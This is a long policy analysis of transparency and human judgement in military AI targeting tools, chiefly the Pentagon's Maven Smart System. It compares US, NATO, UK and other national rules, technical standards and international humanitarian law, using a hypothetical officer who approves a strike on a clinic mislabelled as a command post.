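Troops under attack can generally defend themselves without completing all these steps. For planned strikes, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sets the rules on no-strike lists and collateral damage in an instruction numbered 3160.01. A version from 2009 reduces the method to five questions:

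1. Can staff positively identify the object they want to attack?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon or method reduce the harm?
4. If not, how many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Would that harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and should someone more senior decide?

The other four answers depend on the first. If staff mistake the clinic for a command post, they will study the two houses next door and perhaps choose a smaller bomb to spare them. The method may then produce a careful, low estimate that leaves out the patients inside. AI could make this worse without breaking any rule, because a system that supplies the identification, the choice of weapon and the estimate can repeat the same mistake in all five answers.

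Since 2021, the department has also developed policies to reduce civilian harm and learn from it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that these policies remain formally intact, but that the department has cut the resources for carrying them out. The policies help commanders identify who lives near a target, information that a detector trained on military equipment does not provide.

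### The memo that makes Maven permanent

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a four-page memo that orders officials to turn the Maven Smart System into a "program of record" by the end of September. Such a programme has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. Feinberg wrote that the change would ensure rigorous testing standards and create "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. The memo contains almost two dozen instructions, which bind the officials it addresses.

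A Maven office under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer takes over administration and oversight of the platform from NGA. The under secretary for research and engineering takes over as authorising official, the person who accepts a system's security risks and approves it for use. The contracts will go through an existing Army agreement with Palantir. Their ceiling had already risen from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025.

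Putting one office in charge could make it easier to find out who approved a change to the display, but it could also split responsibility for errors. NGA has a separate programme, called simply Maven, which Manson told DefenseScoop the memo in theory leaves unchanged. If NGA's detector ranked "clinic" second and the platform dropped that label before the officer saw it, NGA could say that its model reported the alternative, and the Maven office could say that the platform displayed the top result as designed. As an intelligence agency, NGA must also follow the standards on sourcing and uncertainty, which do not bind the chief digital and AI officer's organisation.

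Training may benefit most from making Maven a programme of record. Probasco told DefenseScoop that formal training was missing because Maven did not yet have that status, and that the services needed the designation as a signal to take care of training and maintenance. She also worries that a formal programme could stifle the changes that made Maven popular. In her view, Maven grew so quickly because it had very little structure.

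There is no public confirmation that the department met the September deadline. Feinberg had allowed the research and engineering office to adjust the timelines if a task threatened delivery of Maven to the forces. Meanwhile, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a new licence opened the platform to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, from 1 October. About 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer, and the Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application. The Marine Corps said it would publish an implementation plan separately, so commands received access before at least some of the guidance.

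In September, the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). It now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). Using one system saves staff from comparing several screens. But a second system can reveal a mistake in the first, and an officer whose headquarters has retired the others may have no other system to check Maven's output against.

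The memo does not require the department to tell the public about these changes. When DefenseScoop asked how the transition might affect commands using Maven in operations, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to answer, citing operational security. The former senior official found that reason hard to accept from a department whose leaders were posting videos of strikes. An enemy could exploit some details, such as which camouflage defeats a detector, but it is harder to see what it would gain from knowing which office approves the software.

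### Model assessment under the 2026 defence act

Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which is already law, requires a team from across the Defense Department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want Congress to fund more testing until the framework is finished, because Maven is already in use.

A common framework would let officials compare two language models before replacing one with the other, which Maven's managers need to do after the dispute with Anthropic. But a model is only one part of the officer's system. An assessor could confirm that the detector works as its supplier claims without checking whether the platform matches buildings to the right records, shows the date of an image or hides the second label. To check those things, the Maven office would have to test the whole system, including the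 people who use it.

The department has a more precise rule for using AI to develop software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. Developers must treat code from an AI as unverified, and a person must approve changes to functions that affect security or safety. The instruction does not cover recommendations to commanders, so a programmer who uses AI to write part of Maven may have a clearer duty to record the model used than an officer who uses Maven to choose a target.

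### The House and Senate bills for 2027

The House and Senate drafts of the annual National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 (H.R. 8800 and S. 4784) both contain rules on military AI, but they take opposite approaches to decision support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the House wording, and Just Security and Liang describe both texts.

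| | House text | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| **Human judgement** | Pentagon must write requirements on human responsibility and intervention | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" |
| **Decision support** | Names systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force | Covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting |
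| **Transparency** | Pentagon must write requirements on audits and traceability | Systems must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| **Incidents** | Reporting programme for incidents and weaknesses in AI systems across the department | Repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| **Testing and training** | Pentagon must write requirements on both | Tests in realistic conditions; training to question and override outputs |

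The House text covers the officer's software, since it lists planning, target development, matching weapons to targets and recommending attacks. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls that a "big change". But the text orders the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 and lets the department decide what to require. The department could satisfy the order with a strict rule on showing alternative labels, or with another sentence about "appropriate" judgement.

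The Senate text contains more actual requirements, but many of them suit weapons better than decision-support software. It defines ultimate human responsibility partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". The officer's software uses no force, and she can stop a strike by not approving it, so the software could meet that part of the definition without showing her anything about the building. The definition also includes understanding the "operational context of the weapon system", which would help her more if the department read it to include the evidence for a target.

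Two Senate provisions would help her more directly. One would require staff to learn to question, override or disengage AI outputs, and the other would require records of target selection that an investigator could use as a starting point. Recording the "logic" of a selection will be difficult, though, because a supplier's written explanation may not accurately reflect how the model works.

The two incident programmes could also miss the most important mistakes. Suppose a well-calibrated system identifies 100 buildings, each with an 87% probability of being correct. About 13 of the identifications will be wrong even when the system is performing normally. If officers approve strikes on some of those 13 buildings, there may be no record of a system failure. Just Security notes that few of the Senate proposals specifically require reports of civilian harm or of failures in how people and machines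 work together. A useful repository would also have to accept reports that the software worked as designed but the officer trusted it too much.

The Senate text makes the Pentagon's independent operational testing office responsible for ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

Some of the Senate bills behind these provisions go further. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would have another person review uncertain or anomalous outputs, which might catch a building whose second label is "clinic". Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests with realistic numbers of civilians present. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require the department to keep records of targeting decisions. Another bill, which Kelly wrote with Senator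 Tom Cotton, would require it to study how AI affects its staff's skills. The Senate committee took up that study and substantial parts of Kelly's other bill.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgement. The defence secretary could waive the ban only after the department showed that the weapon's error rate was no higher than a trained person's. Based on the Pentagon figures published in 2024, Maven's object recognition would have failed this test, but the test would not have applied to Maven because it advises people. The Senate committee adopted the ban but dropped the waiver and the error-rate standard attached to it.

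None of this was law in early December 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 14 July, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 to open debate on its own version, short of the 60 votes needed. The Democratic leader objected to the bill's overall cost and to Trump's military actions involving Iran. The leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

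Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending, as Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports, and the parties disagree about the total. The AI provisions are not holding the bill up. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and if the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends, it lapses and the next Congress has to start again. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicts that Democrats will scrutinise the Pentagon closely, but that alone would not improve what officers see on their decision-support screens.

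### Binding rules or flexibility?

Supporters of binding rules can point to how quickly policy changed in 2026. In five months, the defence secretary ordered a policy that removes suppliers' restrictions and the president ordered a rewrite of the main directive. Neither order needed a vote in Congress, and a statute would be harder to change. The department will not discuss Maven in public, and a statute would also give legislators a specific question to ask, such as how many systems had passed a required test. William Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum".

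Bender also makes part of the department's case. He worries that controls could constrain AI unnecessarily and that officials would be slow to loosen them as the technology improved. Maven's history partly supports this worry. A law that required months of testing for every new version would have ruled out the overnight retraining for Ukraine. A fixed accuracy threshold could also go out of date, or reward suppliers for testing in good weather. The department can add that delay can also kill people, if an enemy launcher fires while staff are still checking it.

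Those are good reasons to keep technical thresholds out of a statute, or to let engineers fix a failing model before completing the full tests, but much weaker reasons to leave out rules about what a user can see. For years, through several generations of software, intelligence analysts have had to address the age of their sources and alternative explanations. A law that extended those duties to machine recommendations would not need revision each time Maven's model changed, and it would add a few seconds to the officer's reading.

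Neither chamber's text contains such a rule or specifies how much time or information a person needs before an approval counts as judgement. Congress may be reluctant to choose a number of minutes, because the right number differs between a building and a missile launcher. To preserve commanders' flexibility while putting their use of it on record, Congress could instead require the department to set its own minimum for each type of target and report how often commanders waive it.

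## What do NATO, other states and technical standards require?

If the officer is British and works at a NATO headquarters, NATO's principles and her own ministry's directive also apply, even though the red outline on her map may still come from an American platform. Unlike Directive 3000.09, both cover software that advises people, but neither guarantees that she will see the date of the satellite image.

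### NATO's principle of explainability and traceability

NATO's first AI strategy, adopted in October 2021, sets out six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to all types of AI application. Under the explainability and traceability principle, applications "will be appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of review methods, sources and procedures, and NATO or its members will verify and validate the applications.

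Like the American rules, the NATO principle uses the word "appropriately" without specifying who has to understand the system. Its name includes "traceability", but its text doesn't mention logs or model versions. NATO members commit themselves to the principles as a baseline, and the strategy sets no penalty for ignoring them.

NATO created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with one nominee from each member, to put the principles into practice. Under the board's terms, NATO project leaders periodically assess their own compliance. The board is also meant to produce a certification standard, which would be mandatory for NATO's own bodies and voluntary for its members. Work on the standard began in February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected to finish it by the end of that year. In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP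 936, 2024) still described it as under development.

The planned standard would certify a process by examining how a team ran its project. A team could document its data, consult its lawyers and test its model thoroughly, and still build a screen that shows only the top label. Self-assessment has a more obvious weakness, because the people who want to deliver a system also judge it. The revised 2024 strategy could help with that, because NATO wants a network of test centres that can check whether applications meet the principles. In the same document, NATO calls it vital to use generative AI as soon as possible, and the board's terms include a warning against raising unnecessary barriers to adoption.

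### What is known about NATO's Maven

On 25 March 2025, NATO's technology agency, NCIA, completed the purchase of its version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, which runs the Alliance's military operations (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). By August, the system was in use across that command, and the Joint Warfare Centre (2025) was training staff to bring it into NATO's largest exercises.

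Accounts differ on how ready NATO's system is. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, which relays a Reuters report, says NATO declared full technical and operational readiness in June 2026. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, from November, refers only to an initial operating capability. A Bulgarian news article, *Американският изкуствен интелект, който преобразява НАТО в по-опасна военна машина*, may explain the difference. It says the June milestone meant that the system had permission to run on NATO's secret network, while some data feeds and trained staff were still missing. This is plausible, but the article cites no document to confirm it. Permission to run on a secret network would be evidence about the system's security, but would not show that an officer can understand its outputs.

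No assessment of NATO's Maven against the six principles appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether its users see second labels, image dates or test conditions. An assessment would also go out of date quickly. Forces News reports that all 32 members have access to the system and that users can add apps from a range of sources. A 2025 review would therefore not cover a model added with an app in 2026.

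NATO officers disagree about the main risk. Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that the Alliance was "at the foothills of understanding" what Maven could do, and urged care over how data enter and leave it. Colonel Arnel David, who runs the rollout, worries more about middle-ranking colleagues who prefer to stick with PowerPoint. They may be slowing the Alliance down, as he suggests. But the American artillery targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" had also started as a sceptic, so persuading sceptics to use Maven does not ensure that they will check its output carefully.

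### The United Kingdom's JSP 936

JSP 936 is more detailed than anything NATO has published, and it binds the ministry's staff. Its scope includes object recognition in intelligence systems and tools that develop courses of action. In the document, "must" marks a compulsory requirement, and "should" marks good practice that staff ought to follow as far as possible.

| Requirement | Status |
|---|---|
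| Identify AI systems, and products made with AI, as such | Must |
| Record where machine-learning data came from | Must |
| Test a model across its intended conditions, and retest old and new behaviour after an update | Must |
| Monitor performance during use | Must |
| Where AI advises an operator, identify other sources of information and their provenance | Should |
| Design models to explain their outputs and give understandable measures of uncertainty | Should |
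| Have a subject expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions | Should |

The directive's compulsory items mostly concern engineers. They require the officer's screen to tell her that AI produced the label, but she already knows that. The recommendations are closer to what she needs, but the one on other sources is meant to help the ministry judge how strongly the AI influences an operator, and the directive does not say that those sources must appear on her screen. The duty to record provenance appears in a passage about training and test data, so it does not clearly cover the eleven-day-old image behind tonight's label.

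The UK Ministry of Defence takes a position on explanations close to Wood's argument about military dogs. In its directive, the ministry accepts that it can be impossible to explain an individual decision in terms a person would understand, and it relies on performance and testing instead. Testers must cover realistic edge cases and show that the system behaves safely when it meets inputs outside its intended conditions. They must keep test data separate from training data and have a further set for independent verification. These rules are well suited to the problem in the Philippines, where Maven's models failed on jungle after being trained on dusty ground. They help less when a correct detection is matched to the wrong record, unless testers treat the whole platform as the system under test.

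#### Who must approve a system?

Each use of AI is rated for ethical risk, based on how severe and how likely the harm would be. A critical risk goes to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to a minister. A major risk goes to a central body such as the committee that approves investments. Moderate and minor risks stay with the organisation that runs the project, which may delegate them. AI used "in kinetic effects" (broadly, the use of physical force) merits special attention, but the directive doesn't specify whether this includes advice on a strike.

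The rating uses residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. In decision support the main safeguard is usually the officer, so the rating depends on how many wrong recommendations officers are assumed to catch. If a project team assumes that they will catch 95 of every 100, five would get through. At the catch rate of about 62% in the invented headquarters that planted false recommendations, about 38 would. The first rate could keep the decision with the project's own organisation, while the second might send it to a minister. The experiments on automation bias are a good reason to demand a measured catch rate before counting human review as a safeguard.

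Each major defence organisation must also have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its projects have proper assurance. UK Defence Journal reports that all had appointed one by the time of the ministry's 2025 progress report. Each organisation's executive board sends the second permanent under secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can examine. Large or risky projects should also have independent ethics assurance, though the directive does not require it to come from outside the ministry.

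It is harder to establish how well these requirements work. The cover note calls the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. Older systems only have to align as far as possible. The method for rating risks is in Part 2, which is unavailable to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying an ethics tool made with the ministry's research laboratory. An outsider can read who approves a system rated critical but can't check whether a target-recommendation system would receive that rating.

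### When allies with different rules share a picture

A British officer in a NATO headquarters is still bound by British rules. Before British forces use AI developed elsewhere, the responsible senior officer or a delegate must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and the directive calls for a statement of ethical assurance. A detection that an American model adds to a shared map comes from such AI. To vouch for the model, the British would need to know how the Americans trained and tested it, which the Americans may not want to share. An American officer in the same headquarters could act on the same detection without this British assurance.

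In *Europeanising NATO* (2026), the Estonian research centre ICDS writes that European governments had assumed American systems would comply with principles the allies shared. It argues that the second Trump administration has since set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy in favour of speed. The principles have not changed, but the United States, the Alliance's largest supplier of military AI, now has less reason to build systems that comply with them.

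National systems may also contradict each other. Developments Today's *NATO sees a governance race in military AI* reports that a NATO official named Lynch warned that commanders could receive conflicting assessments with no clear basis for choosing between them. Even detectors with identical error rates could produce such a conflict. In the earlier town example, 95% of alarms were correct in testing and 27% in use. If one ally reports the first figure and another the second, the officer sees both for the same building. She could resolve the conflict only if each figure came with its test conditions.

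TVN24 reports that two NATO allies, Germany and France, have not adopted Maven in their own forces. In April 2026, the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying it, saying it was unthinkable for a private company's employees to have access to a national military database. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, replies that customers have full operational control, that the software can run without Palantir staff and that neither the company nor the American government could switch it off remotely. He has an interest in saying so, and readers can't test these claims without access to the system.

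France planned to test its own AI command system in a NATO exercise in June 2026 (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*). The French Army has also built a language model for staff officers, called Berthier.

More systems mean more chances of disagreement, but disagreement can be useful. If a French detector trained on different images also labels the building "command post", that is better evidence than the same label from a second American model trained on the same images as the first. The benefit disappears if the French system has imported the American detection and returns it to the map labelled as French. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* similarly argues that separate NATO and EU approaches are less dangerous than letting them drift apart unmanaged.

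### Rules in Japan, India and Australia

Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for AI in defence equipment under development. They sort equipment into higher and lower risk according to how much the AI influences the equipment's destructive power. Higher-risk projects go through a legal and policy review, then a technical one. This risk test suits decision support better than one based on whether the machine fires by itself, because it takes into account what an output can lead to. But the guidelines govern research and development, so they offer little guidance to an officer already using a finished system.

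India's armed forces received a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024. Its principles include transparency, reliability, security, fairness and privacy. It provides guidance and criteria for developers and evaluators to use in assessing systems, but gives operators no right to particular information.

Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which the defence department's scientists published in 2021, asks how people record what an AI does. It proposes checklists and, for riskier projects, a plan for legal and ethical assurance. It is a research report and does not set government policy.

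### Public statements by China and Israel

In a position paper of December 2021 on military AI, China called on states to keep relevant weapon systems under human control and to follow international humanitarian law. The paper is about what governments in general ought to do, and mainly about weapons. It doesn't describe what a Chinese staff officer sees or what records Chinese headquarters keep. **Its claims about Chinese practice cannot be checked from outside.**

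Israel's statements are more specific. In 2024, the Israel Defense Forces described their systems as tools that help analysts identify targets, and said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives. Taken literally, this is a stronger duty than the British recommendation of an expert check. Outsiders cannot check compliance with it either, because the directives are not public and the statement does not include review times or rejection rates. The term "independent examination" could cover both an analyst who goes back to the intercepts and one who only glances at a name.

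### The EU AI Act's military exclusion

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, and its rules for high-risk systems cover much of what the officer lacks. Once those rules apply, such systems must log events automatically, come with information on their accuracy and limits, and allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing them must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

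The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems to the extent that they are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a company. National security remains the responsibility of the member states. According to the Act's preamble, international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force and other military uses of AI.

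The word "exclusively" matters for dual-use products. Suppose a company sells software that detects people in drone video. If it sells only to armies, the Act does not apply. If it also markets the software to border police, the Act applies and treats detecting people for border control as a high-risk use. If an army's software later goes to the border police, whoever uses it for border control has to make sure it complies. The Act does not apply when an army uses a civilian product for military purposes.

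If a border guard and an artillery officer use the same software, the guard could therefore receive logs and a statement of its error rates, while the officer has no legal right to either. The army may still benefit in practice, since a supplier that has built logging for civilian customers has little reason to remove it. A defence ministry could secure this benefit by asking for the civilian documentation in its contract, but that documentation would cover only the software's use at borders.

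### How IEEE 7001 grades transparency

The standards body IEEE approved IEEE 7001, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, in 2021. Despite its title, it also covers software that recommends decisions, such as medical diagnosis tools. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The standard lists five groups with different needs: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system is graded separately for each group, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Buyers can use the grades to specify a new system or assess an existing one.

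For users, the levels would apply to the officer's software roughly as follows.

| Level | What users receive | The officer's software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General information on how the system works, with example scenarios | A manual explains how the software labels buildings and when it tends to fail |
| 2 | Interactive material for practice | She rehearses on simulated buildings, including a clinic labelled "command post" |
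| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done | She presses "why?" and reads "roof aerials, parked vehicles, military radio signals" |
| 4 | An answer, on request, about what it would do in a given situation | She asks what happens without the vehicles, and the label changes to "clinic" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | With nine minutes left, the screen brings forward the age of the image and the second label without her asking |

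A low level requires very little at the moment of decision. A supplier could reach level 1 with a good manual, even if the screen still shows only "87%". At level 4, the user could ask the system what the score would be without the vehicles instead of guessing from feature weights.

However, a higher level doesn't necessarily improve checking. The standard calls for truthful explanations, but a level 3 system could cite the aerials when it had responded to a blue tint in the image, and nobody would know without testing it. The experiments also suggest that rehearsing with wrong recommendations, which fits level 2, may protect the officer better than a fluent explanation at level 3. A ministry that uses the standard would do well to ask for specific functions and test them with users, because asking only for "level 3" is too vague.

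The grades for other groups vary independently. For investigators, a low level means basic records of the system's inputs and outputs, while higher levels add its decisions and the reasons for them. A force could reasonably ask for a high level for investigators and a very low one for the public during an operation. Families living nearby count as bystanders under the standard, but warning them about the software would also alert the enemy.

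### ISO/IEC and NATO metadata standards

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), a joint standard from the international bodies ISO and IEC, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, from assessing risks to documenting its systems. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them, but the certificate covers the management system, so it would not show that Maven's detector is accurate or its display clear. Two joint publications from 2025 deal more directly with transparency. ISO/IEC 12792 gives buyers and suppliers a common list of the kinds of information they might disclose about a system, and ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes approaches to explaining one. They would make a contract clearer, though the buyer still has to decide what to demand. Under JSP 936, British projects are to review the latest civil standards and adopt them where possible.

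NATO's metadata standards may be of more practical help to the officer. Metadata are data about data, such as the date and origin of an image. The NATO Core Metadata Specification defines common fields for describing information, including who created it and when. STANAG 4774, a standardisation agreement, sets a common format for labels that show how secret something is and who may receive it. STANAG 4778 sets out ways to bind such metadata to the data they describe, including cryptographic methods that reveal tampering. Members decide whether to ratify and implement these agreements.

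If every system that handled the satellite image followed these standards, the image could keep its date as it passed from one ally's network to another's. The standards solve only part of the problem, because the label "command post, 87%" is new information with its own creation date. Unless the software also copies the dates and identities of everything it used, the label will look current even if the image is old. A common format also doesn't require any screen to display these fields. NATO could require each machine-generated label to carry the date of its oldest essential source, the model version and a link to its test conditions. Such a rule would rely largely on existing technology and would help allies whose national rules differ.

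### How the instruments compare

"Outside check" in the table means a check by someone independent of the organisation that develops or uses the system.

| Instrument | Date | Binding? | Covers decision support? | Duty to operators | Duty to keep records | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles | 2021 | Political commitment | Yes | "Appropriately" understandable | Traceability named, no details | Possible through test centres; none prescribed |
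| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 | 2024 | Yes, on the ministry's staff | Yes, by name | AI labelled as such; explanations and uncertainty recommended | Yes, for data, tests and risk decisions | Recommended for large or risky projects, but may be internal |
| Japan's guidelines | 2025 | Ministry guidance for development projects | Depends on the equipment | Indirect, through design | Through project reviews | Ministry reviews |
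| India's framework | 2024 | Guidance | Yes, as military AI | Transparency as a principle | Evaluation criteria | None prescribed |
| Australia's method | 2021 | No | Yes | Through checklists | Asks how people record AI actions | None prescribed |
| China's position paper | 2021 | No | Mainly weapons | None stated | None stated | None; practice cannot be checked |
| Israel's statements | 2024 | Refer to unpublished directives | Yes | Independent examination by analysts | None stated | None stated; practice cannot be checked |
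| EU AI Act | 2024 | Yes | Not if exclusively military | Information and oversight for high-risk civilian uses | Automatic logs for the same uses | For some high-risk systems |
| IEEE 7001 | 2021 | Only by law or contract | Yes | Graded from 0 to 5 | Graded, for investigators | Possible |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Only by law or contract | Yes, through the organisation | Indirect | Documentation of the management system | Optional certification |
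| NATO metadata standards | STANAGs 2017 and 2018 | On members that ratify and implement them | Yes, for the data | None to display the metadata | Common format and binding, no retention period | None prescribed |
| United States: ethical principles and Directive 3000.09 | 2020 and 2023 | Directive binds the department; principles are general | Principles yes, directive no | "Appropriate" understanding; clear interfaces for weapons | Auditable methods and documentation | None outside the department |

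## What does international law require a commander to know?

No treaty requires military AI to be transparent. International humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict, sets out what attackers must do before they strike. If an officer can't meet these requirements with the information on her screen, she has to get the missing information some other way or hold fire. The law may therefore require transparency indirectly, because sometimes only the software holds the information she needs.

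Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states are parties, including Britain. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

### Verification, doubt and proportionality

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, people who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military and humanitarian considerations. An officer therefore need not spend a week verifying a building, but she can't skip a useful check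 that takes almost no time or effort.

The amount of checking needed depends partly on the kind of target. A tank is a military objective by its nature, whereas a building like the officer's is usually one only while fighters use it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is back in civilian service by the time of the strike. The officer's building may also have returned to civilian use. An eleven-day-old image may be enough to identify a fixed radar, but it is weak evidence of what people are doing in a building tonight.

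If doubt remains, Article 50 of the Protocol treats a person as a civilian, and Article 52 presumes that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use. Neither article sets a percentage for how much doubt is enough. A commander who waited for certainty would never attack, and Britain reads the rule on persons as covering only substantial doubt that remains after an assessment of the information reasonably available. If the same reading applies to buildings, the remaining 13% of an 87% score doesn't automatically rule out an attack. But the commander must first assess the available information, and reading one score hardly counts as doing so.

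The hidden label "clinic" also matters because medical facilities lose their protection only if someone uses them to commit acts harmful to the enemy, and even then attackers must normally give a warning first. A building can be a clinic and a command post at the same time. A classifier whose scores add up to one treats the two labels as mutually exclusive, so it cannot represent a building that is both, which is the case where the warning rule applies.

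An attack on a real command post can also be unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose the commander's staff expect the bomb to kill two civilians next door. Those deaths may not be excessive if the post is directing an assault that night, but they may well be excessive if the enemy has already moved its own staff and radios elsewhere. There is no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. Software can estimate the deaths, but the ICRC insists that a person must judge whether they are excessive.

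| Duty | What the officer needs to know | What her screen provides |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | What people use the building for now; how old and how independent the evidence is | "Command post, 87%" |
| Resolve doubt | What else the building could be | Nothing, because the software dropped "clinic" |
| Minimise harm | Which other weapons, aircraft and times are possible | One bomb from one aircraft |
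| Judge proportionality | Who is inside and nearby; what the attack would achieve | A forecast that the occupants will leave |
| Cancel if necessary | Whether anything has changed since approval | No live video |

None of these duties requires the detector's output to come with an explanation, and the officer might fulfil them by watching live video or calling an analyst. Defence ministries can fairly argue that the law regulates attacks and leaves software design to them. This argument weakens as the number of targets grows, because staff with three minutes per target have no time to consult anything except the detector's output.

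### States outside the Protocol

Customary law binds states that have not joined the Protocol. It consists of rules that states consistently follow because they believe the law requires it. A 2005 ICRC study lists proportionality, verification, the choice of less harmful weapons and the duty to cancel among these rules, in civil wars as well as wars between states. Most governments, including the United States, accept the core of these rules. The presumption of civilian status is more contested.

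The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to deny that customary law contained a presumption that people and objects are protected. Since a revision in July 2023, it has told decision-makers to presume this unless the information available at the time, judged in good faith, indicates that they are military objectives. An American lawyer could argue that the 87% on the officer's screen plainly "indicates" a military objective, and another could reply that a number of unknown date and origin indicates very little. The second argument is stronger, but the manual sets no standard for how good the information has to be.

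Türkiye, which is also not a party to the Protocol, keeps its freedom to interpret such rules. In September 2026, as experts were about to agree on a text about autonomous weapons, its delegate recorded a reservation, according to a United Nations transcript. The delegate said that clauses containing the word "must" reflected only the obligations each state already had, and that accepting them did not mean Türkiye recognised them as settled customary law.

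### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander on the information available at the time, even if the decision later proves wrong. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had believed, wrongly, that Soviet troops were about to pursue him, and the judges found that he could honestly have reached that conclusion from what he saw.

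Later courts have asked for more than honesty. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected. Whether the officer met this standard depends largely on what counts as "available". A date she could have obtained with one click or call was arguably available to her, even though her screen did not display it.

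Some of the duty to verify targets falls on a commander's superiors. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote that commanders must set up an effective system to gather and evaluate intelligence about targets. Yet it recommended no investigation into the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which American planners had mistaken for a military supply office. The databases they used to check the target did not contain the embassy's correct location. The committee did not think the aircrew should be held responsible for a target others had given them, or senior leaders for wrong information from another agency. However, it was considering criminal responsibility, which is harder to establish than a failure to verify.

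### Was it reasonable to rely on the score?

Suppose the officer's screen labels a building "command post, 87%" with no source or date. A drone could send a current image in ten minutes, but the aircraft overhead has only nine minutes of fuel left, and the next one would take an hour to arrive. The software predicts that the occupants will leave before dawn, four hours away. She approves the strike, and the building turns out to be a clinic.

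She would first argue in her defence that the image would have come a minute too late for the aircraft. If the occupants were equally likely to leave at any moment before dawn, waiting an hour meant a 25% chance of losing the command post. Taken at face value, the score meant only a 13% chance that the building was something else. Her headquarters had tested the software and told her to use it. Commanders have always relied on staff work that they could not repeat, and an analyst's "probable command post" might have been wrong more often than the software.

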